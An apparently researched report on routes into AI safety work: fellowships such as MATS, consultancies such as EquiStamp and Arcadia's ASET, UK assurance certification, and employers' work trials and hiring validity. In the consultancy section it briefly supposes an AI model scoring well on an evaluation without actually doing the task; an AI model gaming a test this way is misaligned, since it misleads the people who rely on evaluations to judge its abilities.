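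A fellow works 40 hours a week and should expect to meet her mentor for at least one hour a week. Over twelve weeks, that could mean 480 hours of work and 12 hours of meetings, plus written messages between meetings. In an hour, a good mentor can notice that an experiment can't answer the question or that somebody else has already answered it. But a fellow who gets stuck the day after a meeting may have to wait six days to talk it through.

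Mentors describe quite different arrangements in MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in Berkeley, work in its offices, often see their mentor for two or three hours a week and spend about a quarter of their time with other researchers. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays for high-level guidance but will not debug code. The engineer from the bank can debug her own code, so she could manage with those short meetings if she knew what question to ask. She might need an arrangement like the Center's to find the question.

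How much say fellows have over their project also varies by stream. In a stream on building cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who can also pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try out ideas before saying which they prefer. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor, usually the one who pitched it, who makes the main decisions.

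Research managers provide some of the support fellows need between meetings. They see most fellows and mentors every week, help with stalled projects, comment on research plans and keep track of deadlines. They also give career advice and help with applications. MATS asks fellows for a project proposal or research plan, and for a poster that they present at a symposium at the end. These requirements give fellows a reason to settle on a question early, which matters when they have only ten or twelve weeks.

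Mentors seem to find this support modestly useful. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor valued it at $3,000 and reported getting 10% more done because of it. These are mentors' own estimates from more than two years ago, and they don't include what the fellows gained.

Research managers at MATS have often come from other careers. They include a former actuary, a data analyst who spent seven years with a baseball team, and someone who was a US diplomat for a decade. Several took introductory AI safety courses first. This is encouraging for experienced professionals who struggle to get into the field, since at least one large employer will hire them to manage research before they have done much AI safety research themselves.

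### The extension and the search for a job

Twelve weeks is rarely enough to finish and publish research, so fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. During the extension, they receive $7,680 a month, computing resources, an office and some supervision, but are expected to work much more independently.

MATS has given different figures for how many fellows get an extension. Its autumn advertisement says that over 80% of fellows do, while its current guidance says that about 80% of those who apply do. For summer 2026, it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. If the last two figures are both right, nearly all fellows apply. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend on the programme, so the initial twelve weeks are the smaller part.

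To get the extension, a fellow needs a strong project and her mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also judge her two pieces of work without knowing whose they are, which gives her some protection if the mentor is a poor judge. But the mentor has usually also chosen and supervised her, and may be her most important referee when she applies for jobs. This is a great advantage if they get on well, but if they don't, or if the mentor changes jobs and loses interest, few other people in the field know her work.

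About 30 fellows in a cohort of 120, or a quarter, don't continue. Some leave because they already have a job. Fellowships are worst at helping the others, whose stipend and housing stop on a fixed date, while employers hire when they have a vacancy and may take months. If our engineer resigned from the bank for the autumn round, she would have received roughly $12,500 in stipends by December. She would then need savings, a short contract or another grant while she applied for jobs. People with children or a mortgage are less able to take that risk, so some of the most experienced candidates may never apply.

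By the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows saw fewer obstacles to a career in alignment, with the biggest improvements in finding mentors and collaborators. But funding had become more of an obstacle than it was at the start, and over 60% still thought their publication record was holding them back. Twelve weeks with a mentor doesn't leave much time to get a paper through review. In MATS's 2025 survey of former fellows, 7 of the 10 respondents from cohort 7.0 had published something since the programme, compared with only 6 of the 15 from cohort 8.0, who had had less time.

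In the same survey, former fellows described how MATS had helped them. MATS reports that 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The commentary on these figures plays down skills and says that connections and the résumé mattered most, although more people mentioned skills than any other benefit.

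The commentary's reading still has some support. Résumés, connections and references help people get hired without making them better at research, and together they got 75 mentions. So former fellows seem to value MATS at least as much for making their ability visible to employers as for increasing it. This fits what Teichman heard from employers, who trust candidates that someone they know has worked with. But the 123 respondents chose to answer, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful. People also find it hard to tell why they were hired. A fellow may credit her new skills when the employer mainly noticed her mentor's name, or the other way round.

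ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge with more than 200 former fellows, has published similar accounts in *Alumni outcomes*. Several former fellows praise the advice of research managers and senior researchers, and others praise the people they met. One says that the fellowship gave them the legitimacy to approach experts in AI governance. A newcomer who writes to an expert as an ERA fellow is more likely to get a reply, and a survey of skills and connections could easily miss this benefit. ERA picked these testimonials, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

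### Fellowships built differently

Other programmes change one or more parts of this model, and each change eases one problem at some cost elsewhere.

LASR Labs fellows work on projects in teams. This makes good use of scarce mentors, because an hour with the supervisor can help several people at once and team members can solve each other's problems between meetings. It also resembles the way people work at larger research organisations. But a team project is weaker evidence about any one person. An employer who reads the paper can't tell who had the idea and who wrote the plotting code, and has to rely on the supervisor for that. Fellows may also get less practice at choosing a question alone, which is the skill employers find hardest to get.

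The host may hire the fellow in programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI, and in Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Being hired by the host does the most to close the gap between the end of the stipend and a job, because the fellowship serves as a long work trial and the fellow doesn't have to prove herself again to strangers. The host also learns how she reacts when an experiment fails, which hardly any test would show.

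However, a fellow can become too dependent on one possible employer. She may choose projects that suit the company's needs, and if it has no vacancy in her area, other employers may wonder why the company didn't keep her. Hoping for a job there also undermines the independence she would need for assurance work.

These programmes overlap with MATS. Some applicants to MATS for summer 2026 were also under consideration for the Anthropic Fellows programme. According to the Anthropic stream within MATS, its fellows often find long-term work at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. A company can therefore see many of the same people through its own programme and another organisation's. If the two programmes compete for one pool of strong applicants, a second fellowship adds fewer new researchers than it enrols.

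ARENA is a skills bootcamp with no research mentors, and its teachers can reuse the same exercises with each new group. That makes it easier to expand than a fellowship in which every participant needs an established researcher's time. Graduates have better skills but haven't done a long project with a mentor, so they lack a reference from someone who has watched them do research. They will probably need a fellowship or a work trial before a research group hires them, though an engineering team might hire them sooner.

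TARA offers part-time training near where people live. This removes the biggest risk for the engineer from the bank, because she can keep her salary and doesn't have to move to Berkeley or London. If she dislikes the work, she has lost some evenings or weekends. But she will progress more slowly than someone who trains full-time, and meet fewer of the researchers who might later hire her. She could follow it with SPAR, which does provide a mentor, and apply to a full-time fellowship once she had some research to show. That research would raise her score under MATS's formula more than another year of fraud detection would.

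## How consultancies and contract work bring engineers in

Part-time training lets the engineer from the bank keep her salary while she studies AI safety in her own time. A consultancy can pay her to learn it at work, on projects for AI companies, organisations that evaluate models, government bodies or businesses that want to use an AI system.

Suppose an engineer's first client wants forty published tests of AI models moved into a new testing framework. This is software work, so she can start right away. But some of the tests give strange scores, and she has to find out why. Perhaps a model has found a way to score well without doing the task. By the end she has learned a good deal about how evaluations go wrong without being taught. She hasn't had to decide what was worth testing, because the client had already done that.

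How much more she learns depends on how many days the firm can let her spend on work that no client is paying for.

### What a firm can afford to teach

In a hypothetical example, an engineer works 220 days a year and costs her firm $150,000, and the firm charges clients $1,000 per day for her work. The firm covers her cost once it has billed 150 days, or 68% of her time, which leaves 70 days for training, sales meetings and gaps between projects.

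The firm also pays for managers, sales staff, insurance and computers. If her share of those costs is $40,000, the firm must bill 190 days of her time, which cuts her unbilled days from 70 to 30. One six-week gap between projects would use up all 30.

| Daily rate (invented) | Billed days that cover her cost | Billed days that also cover $40,000 of overheads | Days left for training and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
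| $800 | 188 | 238 | None; the firm loses money |
| $1,000 | 150 | 190 | 30 |
| $1,500 | 100 | 127 | 93 |

Each day short of its target costs the firm another $1,000, which has to come from profits on other work or from a grant. A firm that charges more can therefore teach more, as long as clients will pay its rates for someone who is still learning. Often they won't, because a client who pays by the day wants someone who has done the job before. The firm also has a strong incentive to send an experienced person.

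A firm can also avoid the problem by paying engineers only for the hours they work on projects. The engineers then go unpaid between projects, so they lose the steady salary that made a consultancy attractive.

### Firms that serve safety organisations

EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations for research groups, and its business depends on their need for engineers rising and falling. According to its funding application, *Operating Capital for AI Safety Evaluation Infrastructure*, a large set of evaluations can take dozens of engineers two to five months to build. The research group then has no work for them until its next round. EquiStamp keeps a pool of people who know the usual tools and moves them from client to client. It has worked for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Redwood Research, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. An episode of the muckrAIkers podcast,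 *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, credits EquiStamp with the baselines for METR's RE-Bench, the human results that researchers compare with a model's.

This arrangement helps keep trained engineers in the field. If METR hired and trained thirty engineers itself and let them go after four months, many would return to ordinary software jobs.

Still, the work has limits as an education. In *Research Operations for AI Safety*, EquiStamp offers to handle the "grunt work" so that researchers can concentrate on research. After a year of this work, our engineer could probably build any test a researcher described, without ever having designed one. Contributors choose tasks as they come up and work as much or as little as they like. That would suit her while she still has her job at the bank, but resigning for it would be risky.

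EquiStamp is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, which requires directors of such companies to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. EquiStamp overstates this duty when it says it is legally required to choose alignment over profit when the two conflict. The firm's most pressing problem was cash. It paid its people every week, while most clients paid after 30 days and the European Commission paid every six months. With $192,000 in the bank, it could not spend more than that on a month's wages, and it turned down projects even though it was profitable. At our invented engineer's cost of $12,500 a month, $192,000 would support fifteen people if a client took one month to pay, but only two if it took six.

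EquiStamp asked for $400,000 through Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and withdrew the full amount, according to Manifund's records. One commenter called the request a business loan disguised as a grant. Chris Canal, the chief executive, replied that he would have preferred a loan, but that a US government scheme had refused one because his co-founder is British. The money was invested in exchange for a right to shares later. This is an unusual way for a funder to support talent, because the company can use the same money for wages again each time a client pays its bill.

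AE Studio is bigger and makes most of its sales outside AI safety. Its job advert *Alignment Research Manager* describes a consultancy of 160 people that spends its profits on alignment research and has a core alignment team of 25. The company's commercial work includes pricing and marketing systems for Azul Airlines. An earlier advert offered data scientists and machine-learning engineers full-time alignment research "between client projects".

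AE Studio was in effect offering them the unbilled days in the table above. That's a sensible use of time between clients, but the research may have to stop when the next client arrives.

AE Studio has also taken paid alignment work since 2024, when it began collaborating with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Outside researchers usually supply the idea and AE's staff build it. AE is advertising for a research manager at $180,000 to $240,000 a year. Candidates need experience running complex technical projects, but only a working knowledge of machine learning. Experienced managers who struggle to enter the field elsewhere might do well at AE.

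AE Studio has changed its focus several times. It took up brain-computer interfaces in 2021 and alignment in 2022, and it now also offers its research to US defence and intelligence agencies. 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio* says that commercial AI development pays for the alignment work, while AE Studio describes the alignment team as grant-funded. Both may be true, but a funder hoping client profits will replace grants would need to know how much each contributes.

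### Arcadia Impact's evaluation engineers

Arcadia Impact, the London nonprofit behind LASR Labs, also runs the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET). Its co-director Joe Hardie told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that many ASET recruits were experienced software engineers who had never worked on AI safety. He called ASET entry-level only in the sense that people use it to enter the field. For the first round, ASET mostly invited people it already knew, so engineers without contacts had little chance of hearing about it.

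ASET's main project is Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, AISI's testing framework. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* credits Arcadia and Canada's Vector Institute as AISI's partners in creating it. AISI has paid ASET to maintain the library since January 2025 and says it now contains more than 200 evaluations.

Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, describes how some of the engineers joined. Matt Fisher had twenty years' experience when he started as a volunteer in July 2024, and six months later he was the project's main senior engineer, on contract. Scott Simmons contributed 15 to 20 hours a week while working as a senior engineer at an Australian bank, which is close to what our own engineer would need. Jay Bailey already had AI safety experience. He had left Amazon, been a MATS fellow and worked at AISI before he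 became ASET's technical lead.

Volunteers send in code, and ASET's engineers review it. One contributor said that five of his six submissions were reviewed within three working days, with suggestions he learned from. Arcadia collected these comments to support its appeal, so they are probably more favorable than average. Still, newcomers can learn from a senior engineer's detailed code review, and they can get one without being admitted to a program.

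It takes up the reviewers' time, however. Arcadia asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff that autumn and got enough for 1.2, partly because the contract now had to cover VAT. That left about two thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer contributors on time. Arcadia had already been paying some contractors from its own budget, and it warned that without more money most bug fixes and reviews, the part of the work that taught people, would stop. It raised $50,000 on Manifund, so donations were covering part of a government contract, and two of the donors said that a larger funder should take over.

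The insecurity continued, and some time after joining, Bailey wrote in a forum comment that ASET's developers were remote contractors and that a restructuring had left its hiring plans uncertain. But contracts can also lead to research. Draganov and Robertson explain in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that Arcadia's new eight-person alignment team grew out of its earlier work with AISI through ASET and LASR Labs.

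A secondment would bring an engineer closer to AISI's own researchers. She would sit with the people who decide what to test, which a contractor in another country rarely does. Her employer would lend her to the institute for a fixed period and keep her job open, so she would risk much less than a fellow who resigns from a job. When she returned, a hospital group or a bank would gain somebody who can question its AI suppliers. If her employer were an AI developer, though, she would return knowing how the government tests its models, so AISI would have to restrict what she could see.

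### General engineering firms with safety contracts

Obsidian Systems is a software firm specialising in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. It has a multi-year contract on Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK government's research agency ARIA, and has worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. It also builds tools for Groq, which makes AI chips. An engineer there could spend one year helping to prove that AI-written code is safe and the next helping AI hardware run better. Only the first job adds to the number of people working on AI safety, even though the programming might feel similar in both.

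Her next assignment depends partly on what funders decide. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the £59 million programme changed course because AI was advancing faster than ARIA had expected. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy grids and supply chains, and moved towards cybersecurity, where it is now putting £22 million into eight projects. Existing first-round projects could run to their end, and contracts for the programme's software tools did not change. Obsidian's work sounds like part of the tools, so it was probably unaffected. A firm that had hired for the second round would have had engineers with safety experience but no safety client, and most of those engineers would presumably have gone back to ordinary projects.

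Consultancies may employ many more engineers who could do technical safety research. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 firms that offered machine-learning services and had about 3.3 million employees between them. Its central estimate is that 1,121 of these employees are strong machine-learning researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

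The researchers reached their result by running LinkedIn profiles through keyword filters and three language models, and checking the method against 585 CVs that people had rated by hand. The combined method correctly rejected 92.6% of unsuitable CVs, but wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.3 million people would produce more than 240,000 false matches. The researchers therefore had to assume how common suitable people are, from 10% in the smallest firms to 0.1% in the largest, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

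The same method put the number of machine-learning researchers at Anthropic at 9 out of 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues call this implausible and blame missing CV data and assumptions that suited consultancies better than AI labs. But they did have CV data for OpenAI, and still estimated only 96 out of 6,500. The consultancy count could easily be wrong too, in either direction.

It also leaves out many useful people, because people counted only if they could build and train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch. The language models had instructions to reject data scientists and people who mostly apply existing models, so they might well have rejected our engineer, even though she could do most of the work that EquiStamp and ASET sell.

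The second half of the study is more persuasive, because it tested what firms could do. Coefficient Giving paid for it and planned to fund two-month alignment projects afterwards. The team approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied and eight took a paid trial, each with the equivalent of two people working for three days. They had to extend an existing research codebase with a method for making a language model forget chosen information, then document the results. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed.

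So some consultancies can do difficult safety engineering at short notice. Five out of eight is weak evidence about the typical firm, since these eight had volunteered and been selected, and each could send its best people. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two firms worked for free. Schons and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored between 30% and 40%. Those models date from mid-2025, and newer agents might do far better, which would weaken the case for paying people to implement methods that others have already specified.

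Even the strong firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the direction and define a good result, and the field is already short of such people. A consultancy takes less of a vision holder's time than a group of fellows would, because its own managers check the code and keep the schedule. But a thousand more engineers would still need somebody to tell them which experiments matter. Firm size was also a problem, because small firms had few people to spare and large ones wanted bigger contracts.

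### Assurance firms and university units

Much assurance work needs no new research ideas. For example, the Assuring Autonomy programme at the University of York offers, in *Consultancy*, to write a safety case for a client's machine-learning component, or a procedure for complying with new regulations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a hospital's triage model, the argument might be that the model rarely misses an emergency, that staff will notice when it does, and that somebody will check its performance every month.

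York sells its experts' time, and a beginner would learn a lot by working beside them. But clients hire a unit like this for its experts, so it can take on only as many beginners as those experts can supervise.

Commercial firms have to train people because they can't find candidates who already have the skills. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and not practical enough. Smaller firms in particular struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. By the arithmetic above, a small firm that trains a new auditor for forty days gives up $40,000 in fees, and a competitor gets the benefit if it hires her away.

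The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people in all auditing jobs need to know about risk, regulation and the industry they are auditing. Technical testers also need a deep understanding of AI systems. MATS would mark our engineer down because her work in fraud detection is some distance from alignment, but an assurance firm with banks for clients would value her experience of defending a model to a bank's risk department. She might then spend years on credit scoring and never work on the most capable AI systems.

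### The UK's plan for a profession

The government wants to make this route easier to see and trust. In its September 2025 roadmap, it considered certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with people because the other two options need technical standards that are still immature. Courses and certificates in AI assurance exist, but none of the certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, and clients find it hard to tell which are good.

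The roadmap promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurance work requires, and set out what information auditors need from the companies they examine. Certification or a register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. A separate £11 million fund would support new testing methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

A minister announced the consortium nine months later, in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its first-year tasks are the skills framework, the code with a registration process, the information requirements, and recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow.

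Little of this was ready by late 2026. techUK's *One year on*, the announcement for a meeting on 28 September, described the code, the framework and the information map as under way. The industry still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to serve the fund's aims, but the meeting was due to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". If the consortium's first year began in June, the framework could arrive in mid-2027.

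A good certificate would make clients less reluctant to pay for learners. A hospital can't judge whether our engineer is competent to test its triage model, but it can ask for a qualification, and her firm could then bill for her sooner. The certificate would also make her easier for other firms to recruit, which would give her own firm less reason to pay for the course. The government has promised to review the available training once the framework exists and then decide whether to invest more. That decision matters most for small firms, which are least able to lose a trained auditor.

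### When the client is the company under test

Engineers who learn their trade by testing AI developers' models usually work for firms that those developers can stop hiring. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the companies more or less write their own rules and that nobody forces them to use outside experts. Illinois's audit law will require some of them to do so from 2028.

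Suppose one developer provides 60% of a testing firm's income. The firm can keep that client happy without falsifying anything, by agreeing to test only what the developer suggests or by accepting three days of access when it needs three weeks. A new engineer who has worked nowhere else may think this is normal and do the same at her next job.

Individual engineers can also work for both testers and developers. One engineer on Inspect Evals was contracting for Anthropic at the same time. Maintaining a public library while working for an AI company is not improper, but the overlap would be harder to accept if he were judging that company's models. Firms that insist on strict independence, however, will have fewer experienced engineers for newcomers to learn from.

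Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared fund that pays for assessments. Assessors would then be less likely to lose work over a harsh report. The fund might also make demand steadier, so that firms could afford permanent staff and some training. Developers would still supply the money, though, and unless they had to contribute, a company that disliked the results could leave the fund.

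### Where the engineers go afterwards

None of the firms described here reports how many of its engineers still work on safety or assurance a year or two later. Schons and colleagues tested what consultancies could do in three days and did not track the participants afterward. The remaining evidence is individual careers such as Fisher's, which Arcadia described in order to raise money, so it had no reason to mention anyone who tried the work and left.

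Reports of assurance firms losing staff don't fill the gap either, since an auditor who leaves a small firm for AISI is still in the field. An Obsidian engineer who moves from ARIA's project to Groq's has left the field without changing employer, so a consultancy can retain its staff very well and still add almost nobody to AI safety.

Consultancies should find it easier than fellowships to measure how many engineers continue doing safety work. A fellowship has to survey people who left years ago and rely on them to reply. A consultancy that bills by the day already has records of who worked on which project and for how long. It could count the engineers who did at least sixty days of safety work in one year and report how many did so again the next.

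## How work trials test candidates and lead to jobs

A consultancy can assess an engineer over months of paid projects, but an employer filling a vacancy has to decide much sooner. The evaluation nonprofit METR typically works alongside a candidate for about two days before deciding whether to hire them.

### METR's hiring process

METR's *Careers* lists five stages, though a candidate may not go through all of them:

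1. A code screen.
2. One or more take-home work tests.
3. Technical interviews or assessments.
4. Behavioural interviews.
5. An in-person work trial, typically of about two days.

METR pays for the work tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers travel and lodging.

Suppose the engineer from the bank applies. She will probably have little trouble with the code screen. For a take-home test, she might have to write a small evaluation and explain some odd scores, which is harder for someone who has never tested a language model. She does that test alone, and she can rehearse what she says in the interviews about how she handled problems at the bank. During the trial, however, METR's staff can see whether she asks for help when she is stuck and what she does when a colleague thinks her approach is wrong.

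Employers outside AI safety use trials for similar reasons. Linear, a software company, pays candidates to spend two to five days on a real project because it found initiative and judgement hard to assess in interviews.

METR's trials used to be longer. Its older *General Expression of Interest* describes one to three work tests followed, ideally, by a trial of one to four weeks. METR gives no reason for the change. A two-day trial is easier to fit around a job and takes up less staff time, but METR sees much less of the candidate.

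### How long other trials last

FAR.AI publishes its terms in *Research Engineer* and *Senior Research Engineer*. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes its terms in *Senior AI Researcher*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) appoints visiting researchers for about ten weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has advertised an eight-week governance fellowship that it said was meant to find full-time staff.

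| Employer and post | What comes first | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| METR, most posts | Code screen, take-home tests, interviews | About 2 days |
| FAR.AI, research engineer | 72-minute programming test, two interviews | Up to 1 week |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | The same test, a short call, two interviews | 1–2 weeks |
| Palisade Research, senior researcher | Introductory call, paid take-home task, paid trial day | 1–2 weeks |
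| MIRI, governance fellow | Application form | 8 weeks |
| ARC, visiting researcher | Application | Usually 10 weeks |

METR, FAR.AI and Palisade pay candidates for work trials. METR and FAR.AI don't publish their rates, but if FAR.AI paid candidates at the same rate as its research engineers, who earn $100,000 to $190,000 a year, they would get roughly $1,900 to $3,700 a week.

### Choosing between known candidates, or finding new ones

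A work trial may help an organisation choose well without adding anyone to the field. For example, if five finalists for a post at METR have all published evaluations and could all get work at another safety organisation, METR will hire one and the other four will take jobs at other safety organisations.

If the engineer from the bank takes the place of one of them, the trial includes someone nobody in the field would hire on her CV. If she does well and gets the job, the field gains a person, as long as the candidate she beat finds other safety work. A trial adds to the supply of people only when someone unproven can get into it and be hired.

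Most trials in the field are probably of the first kind. An employer who wants somebody able to "hit the ground running", as BlueDot's hiring managers did, will use a trial to check people who already look capable. The stage before the trial matters most, because if reviewers discard everyone without safety research on their CV, our engineer never gets to show what she can do. FAR.AI encourages strong software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply for its research engineer post, and the first test it lists is in programming, which she could pass.

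ARC offers the clearest case of a trial that makes a permanent job easier to get. Most of its team joined as visiting researchers, and ARC says that hiring someone directly into a permanent post has "significantly higher requirements". Ten weeks of good work can therefore make up for a thinner record. Most successful candidates still have a strong background in a subject such as mathematics or physics, though they are unproven in alignment.

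Early tests can also exclude people who would have done well. In an appendix to LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), Beth Barnes recalls that she nearly had a panic attack during the coding test for MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp, and probably scored below the usual threshold. She took part anyway and found in pair programming that she wasn't much slower than people with strong reputations. She went on to run the evaluations team that became METR, which now screens applicants with a coding test. This is one case, and we know about it because she succeeded.

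### How well assessments predict performance

Psychologists who study hiring judge an assessment by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later performance at work. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for prediction, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly.

For more than twenty years, the standard reference on how well hiring methods predict job performance was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that this summary and similar work had overestimated how well most methods predict performance, because they adjusted too much for a narrow range of scores. If a company hires only high scorers and then studies its staff, their scores are bunched together and the test looks less useful than it was for the full range of applicants,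 so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. The size of the adjustment came from studies that had followed applicants into the job, but about 80% of all the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire those people, so there was little bunching to correct.

A follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new estimates side by side:

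| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Validity that about nine settings in ten should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A newer analysis, limited to studies from this century, gives an even lower figure for mental ability tests, 0.23. Some critics reply that bunching can also matter among existing employees, which would make the new estimates somewhat low. Sackett and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it rarely makes much difference.

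The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity outside technical AI safety, added a mental ability test to one of its hiring rounds and lowered its confidence in work tests because a 2016 update of Schmidt's summary ranked mental ability tests higher. In the later revised figures, work samples predict job performance at least as well as mental ability tests.

Work samples are the closest thing in the table to a two-day trial. A trial has some advantages, since it lasts longer and several people can watch. But in a work sample, everyone does the same task and is scored in the same way. If one finalist in a trial fixes a bug and another designs an experiment, their results are hard to compare, and the team may choose the person they liked more, which makes the trial closer to a long unstructured interview. METR could avoid most of this by giving each finalist the same problem and having staff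 write down their scores before discussing them.

Sackett and colleagues also point out that work samples don't suit jobs in which people learn the necessary skills after they start. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find new people through trials. A two-day task in AI safety will favour a finalist who has used the tools before over one who would be better at the job in six months.

People also behave differently on trial than they do in everyday work. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone can do with full effort, from typical performance over a long period. A soldier repairing a radio while an observer checks off each step is their example of maximum performance. Nearly everyone can work hard for two days with a job at stake, but a research engineer also needs to keep going in the fourth month of a project that isn't working, and no employer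 can see that in two days.

### What the best of five is worth

Suppose an employer has five finalists and hires the one who scores highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score out of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically spread around the average.) Some of that lead is luck, and the validity gives the share that carries over into the job:

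Expected gain in performance = validity × 1.16 standard deviations

The gain is relative to picking one of the five at random. The last column below applies to a choice between two finalists, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Validity | Gain from hiring the top scorer of five | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 60% |
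| 0.42 | 0.49 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 67% |

At a validity of 0.3, the new employee would on average perform at about the 64th percentile of people like the finalists, and at 0.5, at about the 72nd. That gain is useful over several years of work, but even at 0.5 an employer choosing between two finalists picks the weaker one a third of the time.

The real gain from a trial is probably smaller, because earlier stages have already screened the candidates. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and mental ability tests, and found an average validity of 0.47. An employer with good tests and interviews might be near 0.5 before the trial starts, so the trial is worth only what it adds to that. Finalists who have all passed the same tests also differ less from one another than applicants do.

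### A senior researcher's second thoughts

There is hardly any evidence of this kind about AI safety researchers. The best-known figures come from LawrenceC's post, in which an anonymous senior researcher reports reviewing their first meetings, all before 2021, with 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking them up online. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

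The average shows that this researcher was neither too harsh nor too generous overall, but not that the first impressions were accurate, because someone who rated people at random around the right average would get the same result. The typical change of 1.37 is more informative. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8, so it covered almost half of the range in use. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

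These figures aren't enough to calculate a validity, because the researcher didn't report the standard deviation of the ratings. If the old and new ratings have the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of r, the variance of the changes is 2s²(1 − r), which here is 1.37², or about 1.88. If s were 1.0, the correlation would be 0.06, and the first impressions would have been nearly worthless. If s were 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58, higher than for any method in Sackett's table.

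The researcher also guessed the early ratings in retrospect, as the post acknowledges. People tend to remember having seen a success coming, so the true first impressions were probably less accurate. But those impressions came from single meetings, and two days of shared work should reveal more, though the 60 ratings don't measure how much.

Barnes had based hiring decisions on everything from a quick look at a CV to an extended trial, and she says in the same post by LawrenceC that she felt very uncertain in most cases. She cared most about how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Candidates' results also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. A finalist may therefore look worse simply because her host is busy that week.

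### What happened after the trials

No employer appears to have published how many of its technical AI safety trials end in an offer, or how many of the people hired this way are still in the field a year later. ARC has said that most of its team began as visitors, but this doesn't show what share of visitors were hired, since eight former visitors on a team of ten could have come from a pool of ten visitors or eighty.

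The fullest account is older and covers Open Philanthropy's hiring of generalist research analysts. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a round with three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month paid trial. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial and 12 took part. Nearly all of them assessed the likely impact of the organisation's farm animal welfare programme, along with other projects closer to their interests. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, plus a fifth person who skipped the trial because their work tests were so good.

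In most cases, the hiring team felt it needed about two months to tell whether an analyst would fit. Muehlhauser doubted that even an improved trial could give a clear answer much before four to six weeks. This is evidence against two-day trials, though perhaps weaker evidence for engineers than for analysts. Much of the analysts' work was new to Open Philanthropy too, so nobody could show them what a good result looked like. It is easier to tell whether an engineer's code runs and whether her experiment answers the question. Two days may be enough to judge that, though probably not her research taste.

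Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that Open Philanthropy had plenty of good applicants. More than a hundred had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims, and he suspected that several of those it turned down could have excelled there. Open Philanthropy lacked clear enough work and training materials to take them on, which a longer trial can't fix.

The Effective Altruism Foundation ran a shorter version for two posts, in operations and research. Out of 66 applicants, four reached a trial week. The foundation offered jobs to two of them and a longer trial to a third. It was pleased with the process but said it couldn't tell how well any of its measures predicted performance at work. For the research post, scores from the first stage were almost uncorrelated with scores on the work test (−0.06), though the sample was tiny.

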